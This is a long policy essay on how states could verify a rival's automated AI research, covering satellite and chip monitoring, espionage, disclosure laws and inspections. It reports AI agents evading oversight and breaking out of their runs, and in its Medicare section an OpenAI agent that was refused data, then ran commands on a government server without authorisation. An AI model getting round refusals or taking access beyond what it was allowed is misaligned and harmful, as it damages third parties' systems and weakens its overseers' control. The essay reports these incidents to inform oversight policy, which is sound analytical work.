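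Defining dangerous systems by intent doesn't help much either. Under the definition in *The LLM Mirage* (2026), an AI system counts as a weapon if it has a harmful purpose and someone could use it for harm immediately or after minor changes. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not qualify. This sensibly protects civilian research on specialised systems. But the test of minor changes excludes no coding agents, because a single instruction can move an agent from a bank's software to a frontier developer's, so the classification depends entirely on intent, which the rival cannot see.

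Declarations were more useful in the nuclear case, even though civilian and military enrichment use the same plants. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed countries without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium if they let inspectors verify that it stayed in peaceful use. Inspectors could compare the uranium they found with the amount a country had declared. When a developer copies better training code from one project to another, nothing goes missing from the first, so an inspector would need some other record, perhaps from the chips themselves.

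An unchecked declaration reassures nobody when it is made, but it makes later evidence easier to interpret because it settles in advance what would count as cheating. Suppose a leak shows that agents are rewriting training code on a particular cluster. If the developer had said nothing about the cluster, this would look like ordinary work at an AI company. If the developer had declared the cluster for customers only, the rival would know that the developer had lied. The developer's own staff would know too, and might report it.

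Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology falls in the dead zone, states should try to regulate behaviour rather than possession. They acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This may be tolerable for cyber-attacks, where each incident does limited damage. With automated research, the first clear sign of a violation might be the finished model. Daley writes that a monitoring system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

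States could instead make research use look different from ordinary use. Long-range missiles and space rockets were hard to tell apart in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union launched both from the same sites. By the end of the decade, missiles were moving into silos while space rockets stayed on open pads, and arms control became easier. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

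A government could confine automated AI research to separate buildings with their own chips. Rivals could then better estimate how much of it was being done, provided they believed none was happening elsewhere. Developers would resist because they could no longer move chips between customers and experiments as demand changed. The buildings would also be an obvious target for a frightened rival, so a state would have little reason to build them unless it expected the rival not to sabotage them.

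## What could a rival see without permission?

A government with no access to a rival's laboratories can still photograph data centres, add up chip sales, test released models and recruit spies. It can learn a good deal this way about the rival's computing capacity, but much less about whether the rival's chips are serving customers or running AI research.

### Photographs of buildings

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In one case Epoch AI's researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and matched them with those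 at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Analysts can estimate how much power the chips can draw by counting the cooling units. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. The researchers got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

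Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above one building's cooling towers. A second building had no vapour and still had a crane above it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. In August, the campus had an estimated 170 megawatts (MW) of power for computing and chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

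If that power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure lies between about 120 and 240 MW, a twofold range. The share of chips used for AI research is far more uncertain. Huawei and its customers could be using a tenth of the chips for this research or six-tenths, a sixfold range, and a shift between the two need not change anything outside the building. The images often don't show who is using the chips, because developers rent computing power under secret contracts.

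Satellite images are better for checking claims about construction. In April 2025 the company building a large data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Once a site is running, ordinary images show little change. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its thermal images can show which buildings have started drawing power, but they can't show what the chips are computing, because any busy chip gives off heat.

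Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 78%). Only three of its 86 sites are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Intelligence agencies have better imagery, but they also need to know which locations to photograph.

### How small a site can hide

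Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how the outside signs fade as a site shrinks.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What stands outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container |

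One analysis puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. That figure rests on a single open study, whose image classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, the analysis suggests that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide.

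A secret site full of Huawei chips would use more electricity than one with the same computing power from smuggled Nvidia chips, so it would be easier to find. At Horinger, each H100 equivalent takes about 2 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as in the table.

A rival could also look for a data centre's power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is more confident than Koopmanschap and Barten because a very large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can photograph the transmission lines, and the commentary considers it unlikely that any large data centre now relies on buried ones. The lines show only that something at the end of them uses a lot of power, so the commentary also suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into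 a data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes that a meter inside the building might distinguish training from inference, but the operator would have to let someone install it.

A hidden site would be small by frontier standards. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That implies Colossus 2 has well over a million H100 equivalents. A secret site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have less than a tenth of that and would struggle to match the biggest training runs. But most experiments in AI research use small models, so a hidden site would suit automated research better than frontier training.

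### Chip sales and smuggling

A rival can use chip sales to estimate the maximum number of AI chips at all of a country's sites, including sites it hasn't found. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Much of the remaining 3.4 million probably belongs to smaller known firms, which leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for.

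In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow. They add that new training methods may let many scattered sites train a model together, which would make the size of any one building less informative.

Smuggled high-bandwidth memory would let China make more chips, but Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling in ten times China's own 2028 supply would bring Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. If those projections hold, Washington can be fairly confident about how many chips China can make for itself.

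The American government knows less about the chips China rents. American export rules did not cap remote access to chips through cloud companies, according to the online article *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which found no public figure for how much China rents. A Chinese laboratory could run its agents in a data centre in another country, and photographs of Inner Mongolia would not show them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like know-your-customer records, for which sellers would have to identify their buyers.

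### Papers, hiring and released models

Scientists can reveal a project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, and he had inferred the purpose of the research, which satellite images rarely show.

The same inference from silence is much weaker for AI. IFP points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on training in 2022. Companies have since disclosed far less, but competition is enough to explain that, so a rival learns little from it.

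Hiring is also an ambiguous signal. A lab that had automated its research might stop recruiting engineers, but so might one that was short of money. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. Such monitoring could still expose a secret government project if several well-known scientists left their jobs at once and stopped appearing in public.

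Released models are the best outside evidence of what a developer can do, because anyone can test them. Based on past trends, IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also measure how much computing power each copy needs and estimate how many agents a given stock of chips could run. They can't tell what those agents would be doing, or whether the developer has kept a better model for its own staff.

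### Spies and leaks

Without permission, a rival would learn about internal use mainly through human sources and electronic interception. In 2026 a transcript leaked in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and how it trained and deployed its models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* found the transcript's level of detail as important as its content, and checked several of Liang's claims against technical papers and supply-chain data.

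An intruder in a laboratory's network could learn still more. A spy who copied the files behind Anthropic's automation index could calculate similar figures without waiting for the company to publish, and could also read about particular tasks, including those that still needed people. But a company expecting spies can plant false records, and a foreign intelligence service would have trouble checking them against other sources.

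### What Washington missed about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, is the standard example of an advance that foreign observers missed. AI Frontiers quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief*, an American national security publication, that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The publication inferred that the intelligence agencies had not done enough to provide a warning. A week after the release, President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

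These statements are weak evidence of an intelligence failure. An official can be surprised because nobody warned him or because he didn't read the warning, and Trump's remark doesn't show what his agencies had told him.

DeepSeek had hidden little. It released a preview of its reasoning model, R1, in November 2024, and in December it published a paper on R1's base model, reporting that the final training run used about 2,000 Nvidia chips.

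Observers found it harder to agree on what the achievement meant. Days after R1 appeared, Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. That number and the smaller one for the training run can both be right, because a company may own many more chips than it uses for one run. But an analyst who relied on the smaller number would credit clever algorithms, while one who relied on the larger would suspect that DeepSeek was getting chips despite export controls.

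R1 was also an easy case because DeepSeek published the weights. If DeepSeek had kept the model for its own researchers, the same observers might have learnt nothing for months.

### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold, who cites the DeepSeek case in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM requires states to observe more than they can. He thinks they will watch computing power, chips and data centres, which are easy to count but poor guides to progress. He would have them also track new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data. That is sensible advice, but these are mostly found in people's heads and files, so a state that followed it would have to spy more.

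He also worries about speed. If a breakthrough took only days, each side would know that the other had to strike at once or risk being too late, which would give both a reason to strike first. Satellites would help little because they give no warning when a developer moves existing chips to research. They do give ample warning of new capacity, since Horinger's buildings took about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to full operation.

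Arnold also expects AI development to be spread across too many sites for a rival to track. He counted at least a dozen American labs building frontier models in August 2025, some with several sites, and more in Europe. This seems the least pressing of his worries for now, since only a few companies have enough chips for recursive self-improvement. It would become more serious if smaller clusters were enough.

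The last problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself cause escalation. A break-in meant to check on a laboratory's progress can also copy its methods, and the victim cannot easily tell which the intruder wanted. The same access could be used for sabotage. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Intelligence that seems reassuring may therefore have been planted.

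Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND paper that the race creates the danger with or without MAIM. Their reply applies to all four problems, and abandoning MAIM would not help anyone see more of a rival's work. But a mistake can do more harm under MAIM, because a government that has committed itself to sabotage may attack a harmless laboratory, whereas one that misreads its rival in an ordinary race may waste money on a crash programme. Arnold himself wants to repair MAIM rather than discard it, with more indicators and clear thresholds for action.

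### Two countries with different blind spots

Beijing and Washington cannot see each other's AI development equally well. Much information about American developers is public. Local governments post building and air-quality permits online, which list generators and sometimes include blueprints. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. In August 2025 Arnold called security at even the biggest American laboratories "shockingly lax", though he saw some signs of improvement. Chinese spies may therefore have learnt a good deal about how American companies use their models, but there is little public evidence of what they obtained.

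Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. They have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, and the government faces few limits on monitoring its citizens for signs of spying. But leading Chinese firms release the weights of many of their models, which American analysts can download and examine. Washington can therefore measure China's published models well, though it knows much less about work inside the laboratories.

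A halt in open releases could serve as a crude warning sign. If a Chinese company that had published its model weights for years suddenly stopped, American analysts would notice, much as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. But the analysts could mistake a commercial decision for a secret programme.

To improve the American view of Chinese AI development, IFP recommended in August 2026 that the NSA, CIA and FBI direct more of their intelligence collection at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers, chip companies and the firms that run laboratories' computer systems. A joint organisation would combine human sources with intercepted communications, and analysts would warn when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk or broke a commitment.

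IFP also recommends that the agencies find out, without China's help, where China has large amounts of computing power and how it uses that power. They would combine satellite and infrared images, spying and chip accounting. IFP compares this with the way American intelligence on nuclear material supports international inspectors. It expects the agencies to do much of the verification if governments strike a deal before better verification technology is ready. Any deal would depend on confidence that the other side had no large unreported data centres.

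The same recommendations would make it harder for Beijing to see what American laboratories are doing. IFP wants the agencies to help American companies track and mislead foreign spies, including AI agents sent to steal research. Companies have good reason to want this help, because stolen models are a serious danger. But a Chinese officer trying to confirm that an American laboratory had *not* begun a recursion would face the same deception as a thief. If Washington blocks this kind of spying, Beijing will depend more on what American companies and officials choose to tell it.

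## What is disclosed now, and would a rival believe it?

At the end of 2026, nearly everything a foreign government can openly read about a developer's internal use of its AI models comes from the developer. Some American laws now require reports on internal use, but the most useful reports go to state officials in confidence, and no American law in force requires a company to disclose how much of its AI research its AI agents do.

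### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic publishes its automation index and its risk reports, and OpenAI announces milestones such as its research intern. Both companies also publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the dangers they found. System cards accompany products, so a model used only inside the company may not get one. The cards can still be frank. According to The Next Web, OpenAI admitted in the launch material for its flagship model, Astra, that the model still sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

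Companies decide for themselves when to publish, and sometimes an embarrassing incident prompts them to. Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and disclosed the breakouts it found, only after OpenAI's first incident became public. A rival reading these documents learns what a company looked for and was willing to admit, but cannot tell what the company never looked for.

### What the law requires

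California was the first American state to pass a safety law for frontier developers, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

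A rival would want to read those summaries, but very few people will see them. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not cover them. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. The federal government therefore has no clear way to get them, even if it wanted to use them to reassure China.

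The summaries might also leave out what the rival cares about. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a developer could hand all its research to AI agents and have nothing to report if it judged that none of the listed dangers followed. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it might not cover a government programme to automate AI research, which might frighten a rival most.

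The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's language, including the definition of catastrophic risk, but is stricter in some respects. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and the state must agree to any change in the schedule for summaries. New York officials may also pass the summaries to "other governmental entities". The act does not define that phrase, but the context suggests it means American agencies. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

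The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates models that developers place on the EU market. Providers of the most capable ones must assess serious risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that an agent writing code for the company's next commercial model is essential to a product. Until a regulator or court accepts that argument, a model that stays inside the company is probably exempt.

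China's rules make a similar distinction. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese developers do publish detailed technical papers, and some include costs. DeepSeek's paper on the base model for R1 gave the cost of the final training run but expressly excluded earlier research and experiments, where any spending on automated research would appear.

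Two American bills would go further. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, "when unprompted" could exclude the ordinary case, in which an engineer tells the agent what to do.

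| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Who receives reports on internal use | Would fully automated AI research have to be reported for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California officials; the public sees only the framework | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | New York officials; the public sees only the framework | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | The European Commission, for models on the market | Probably not, if the model stays in-house |
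| China's Interim Measures | In force | Nobody | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The Department of Commerce; the public would see only the framework | Apparently only if the developer saw a catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | The federal government | Yes, if the model showed the ability unprompted |

Even if both bills passed, a foreign government would receive nothing directly. The bills would help reassure rivals mainly by giving Washington more information about its own companies, which it could then share.

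### Which information would a rival want most?

IFP wants five kinds of information shared. The first is general measures of AI capability and the science behind them, such as how much a model improves with more reinforcement learning. The second is how well models do the tasks of AI research. The third is figures on each company's own automated research, and the fourth is the company's risk management and any incidents. The fifth is the model behaviour specification, a document setting out the values and rules that a company trains its model to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs.

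A rival worried about intelligence recursion would most want the company's own figures, because they show what is happening inside it. Besides the measures of chips and human review described earlier, IFP's list includes how research staffing changes as AI use grows. A company whose agents used ten times as many chips as a year earlier, while its staff reviewed a shrinking share of their work, would look very different from one whose human review had grown along with its chip use.

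The general science would be more useful to a rival that wanted to catch up. IFP plays down this danger, arguing that the leading companies in both countries probably know most of the science already. If so, publishing it would do little harm, but it would not reassure anyone either. Incident reports matter to a rival that fears an American loss of control, but they could also alarm it, since each one describes a safeguard failing. A behaviour specification describes how a company wants its model to behave, but the company could have an unpublished model with different instructions.

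IFP wants Congress to require companies to publish their behaviour specifications and how they manage risk, to require incident reports to the government, and to protect whistleblowers. Companies would share the rest, including the first three kinds, voluntarily. This is a reasonable choice for a domestic regulator that wants to avoid burdening companies, but it is less suited to reassuring a rival, because a company with something to hide could decline to publish the figures the rival most needs.

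### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long time with access to its staff and records, whereas an ordinary tester gets a finished model for a few days or weeks. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest public example.

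Even when AI companies give outside reviewers access, they can limit what the reviewers examine and publish. Anthropic cut much of the evidence from METR's report before publication. OpenAI set the terms when it brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the July breakout. Fortune (2026) reported that their review covered only about a week around the attack on Hugging Face and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A rival that believed the review could still worry about what happened in the weeks before and after.

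An evaluator on these terms could tell Beijing only what the company had already cleared for everyone. That might still be useful if the parties agreed in advance on a short statement, published at fixed intervals, that revealed no methods. It could confirm, for example, that people still chose the research problems, that agent-designed experiments used fewer than a stated number of chips, and that the evaluator had seen every large cluster. The company would have to give up its right to edit the statement, and the evaluator would have to be free to report that the company had refused access, so that Beijing could learn something from a missing statement.

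The value of this depends on how independent the rival thinks the evaluator is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the rival starts with a 0.2 probability that a developer is bidding for dominance, and that an unchecked declaration lowers this only to about 0.18. If an honest evaluator approves 95% of harmless developers and mistakenly approves 30% of dangerous ones, its approval would lower the estimate to about 0.07. If the rival thought there was an even chance that the company or the American government was dictating the statement, approval would lower the estimate only to about 0.14. Beijing might well have that doubt about METR, an American organisation that depends on American companies for access.

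An evaluator also sees only the company that invited it, so it could say nothing about a military project elsewhere or about research by a friendly firm using computing power that the firm had bought.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk, the game theorists' term for statements that involve no sacrifice or risk, does little to reassure a rival. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states build trust through costly signals, gestures that a trustworthy state will make but that would require too great a sacrifice from an untrustworthy one. If the gesture is too small, an aggressive state can fake it, and if it is too large, even a peaceful state will not make it for fear that the other side will take advantage.

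Disclosure can work as such a signal if the rival believes that a liar would run too great a risk of being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 from convincing its rival, because the rival drops its plans for sabotage, and loses 4 in secrets by publishing figures on research chips. A restrained state then gains 6 overall. A state bidding for dominance would publish false figures, and it also gains 6 if nobody finds out, because a convincing fake must give away some real secrets. If being found out would reduce that gain by 20, lying is worthwhile only while the chance of exposure is below 0.3. The figures can therefore reassure a rival that believes a liar's chance of exposure is higher than 0.3. If exposure would reduce the gain by 40, the threshold would fall to 0.15.

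The legal penalties for lying are small by this standard. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but caps the fine at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and the leading laboratories bring in far more. New York will allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

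A company that lies is more likely to be exposed by its own staff. California forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious risks who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules raise the chance that American officials will learn of a lie, but they do not protect an engineer who tells a foreign government, and American officials might have reasons not to share what they learn. A suspicious rival may see the rules as a way for the American government to find out first.

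A company also has audiences that want to hear different things. Investors like to hear that AI has transformed its research, especially around a share sale. Regulators considering new limits, and foreign governments considering sabotage, might be calmer hearing that little had changed. A rival therefore cannot correct for bias by always adjusting a company's claims in the same direction. Anthropic's shift in 2026, from a reassuring public risk report in August to its November statement to financial regulators just after its shares began trading, could support a suspicion of either understatement or exaggeration.

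The November statement deserves more weight than a blog post would, because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits and prosecution. It was also the less comfortable thing to tell regulators, since crossing the threshold for doubled progress brings extra duties under the company's own policy. Admissions that go against a company's interests are usually the most believable, so OpenAI's warning that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight is good evidence of a problem, but a claim that its safeguards were adequate would need checking.

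A company can also speak only for itself. Anthropic can describe its own laboratories but not OpenAI's or a classified programme. Washington could speak for the whole country, but it would be passing on figures it had not checked, and if they were wrong, a rival might take a company's mistake for a government's lie. American state laws also let companies remove trade secrets and matters of national security from what they publish, and describe the deletions only as far as those concerns allow. A reader in Beijing may be unable to tell whether a company deleted something to hide a training method from competitors or a government contract from China.

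### The agent in the Medicare portal

Notifying someone of an accident should be easier than reassuring a rival about research. A 2026 case shows how one company handled notifying a friendly government.

On 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called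 the impact "relatively minor".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
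| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the first 54 days, so a promise of prompt notice could not have helped during that time. It found the breach when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the July attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had learned of their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection.

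The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. About a week earlier, Marles had met Altman in person, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is not publicly known whether Altman had heard about the breach by then. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay. But the Australian government was slow too, taking nine more days to pass the news from the agency to his office. Officials worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

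The run counts as internal use. The tabled documents describe an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls it a "research model". OpenAI found it among its own evaluation and training runs, and no customer had asked for the work. But the agent was looking up health statistics, not doing AI research. This was probably a training exercise or a test, although OpenAI has not said which. The case is therefore good evidence about how internal models escape and how companies report escapes, but very little evidence about automated AI research.

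OpenAI probably broke no reporting rule. Under SB 53, a reportable incident must involve death, injury, a catastrophe on the scale described earlier, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe. A break-in that exposed file names and aggregate statistics is none of these. Australian law did not cover it either, so disclosure was up to the company. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring disclosure. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October.

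On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, but the government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this does not yet create a duty to report or set a start date. The government also expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which is sensible because it gives them less reason to hide incidents.

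The incident involved an American company and an American ally, the damage was minor, and neither side suspected the other of hostile intent. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the ministry's security staff might have found the intrusion during the 83 days before OpenAI sent its email. They would have seen an unknown, apparently American program breaking into a government server, and had to decide whether it came from a company's test or an intelligence agency.

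## What happened when states tried to open their research to rivals?

A government that wants to reassure a rival can go beyond publishing reports and let the rival's experts visit its laboratories. Between 1991 and 1994, British and American scientists toured germ laboratories in Russia, and Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Connecticut. The visits did not end either side's suspicions. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such efforts usually fail because an inspection open enough to reveal cheating often also reveals things that may weaken the host.

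### Open enough to convince, closed enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other would offer something in return for a promise not to. For an agreement to work, the watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but it must not learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack, or to build up its own forces to exploit what it has seen. They call this tension the transparency-security trade-off. When it is severe, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the arming continues even though both states would prefer a deal.

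In the model, a state has no incentive to cheat when δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k. Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given year, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success, S is what the deal saves by avoiding conflict, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ is how much next year counts relative to this one. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 2, G is 5, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success each year, inspectors need a 31% chance of noticing it to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 40%, they need a 91% chance of noticing. Automated AI research might succeed quickly once a developer had committed its chips to it, so an agreement to limit it would probably need very open inspections.

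Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that an honest state never sets off an alarm. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, because a state could be punished without having cheated. False alarms would be common with AI research, since ordinary coding looks much like the work rivals fear.

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of one security service. That service had hidden the weapons programmes, and it also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded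 in 2003.

The trade-off can be mild if negotiators design the inspections well. In talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States at first demanded access to any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. It later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

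Trachtenberg's simpler explanation, in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), is that the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. This may explain part of the change in Soviet policy, since Gorbachev had different aims from his predecessors, but it does not explain why Washington backed away from its own proposal.

### What a rival might learn inside an AI laboratory

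An inspection could expose the unpublished methods in agents' work records. It could also expose the models themselves, because access to the machines could help a thief copy their weights. A complete list of data centres would help a saboteur choose targets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to object to revealing where all the chips are.

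Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder at privately run sites with no security role in countries with a free press. American AI laboratories seem to fit this description, but they benefit less than a fertiliser company would, because their methods and models are what a rival would want to steal, and some of the laboratories also work for the Pentagon.

Honest disclosure can also alarm a rival by showing it how far behind it is. In October 1961 the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union. The speech was meant to reassure allies and discourage Soviet pressure on Berlin. Some historians think it was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

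Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this danger. In the model, a state gladly shows its strength, because a strong state can bargain for better terms. A laboratory that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its strength.

In the earlier sabotage example, the rival strikes if it puts the chance of a bid for dominance above 0.4. Suppose its estimate is 0.3, so it does not strike, and it accepts an invitation to visit the laboratory. The visitors are satisfied that people still direct the research, and the estimate falls to 0.2. But they also see an unreleased model far better than anything they have at home, and they conclude that they would lose 250 instead of 100 under the other state's dominance. The threshold falls in proportion, to 0.16. The estimate is now above the threshold, so the visit leads the rival to strike, even though the laboratory was honest and its research was harmless.

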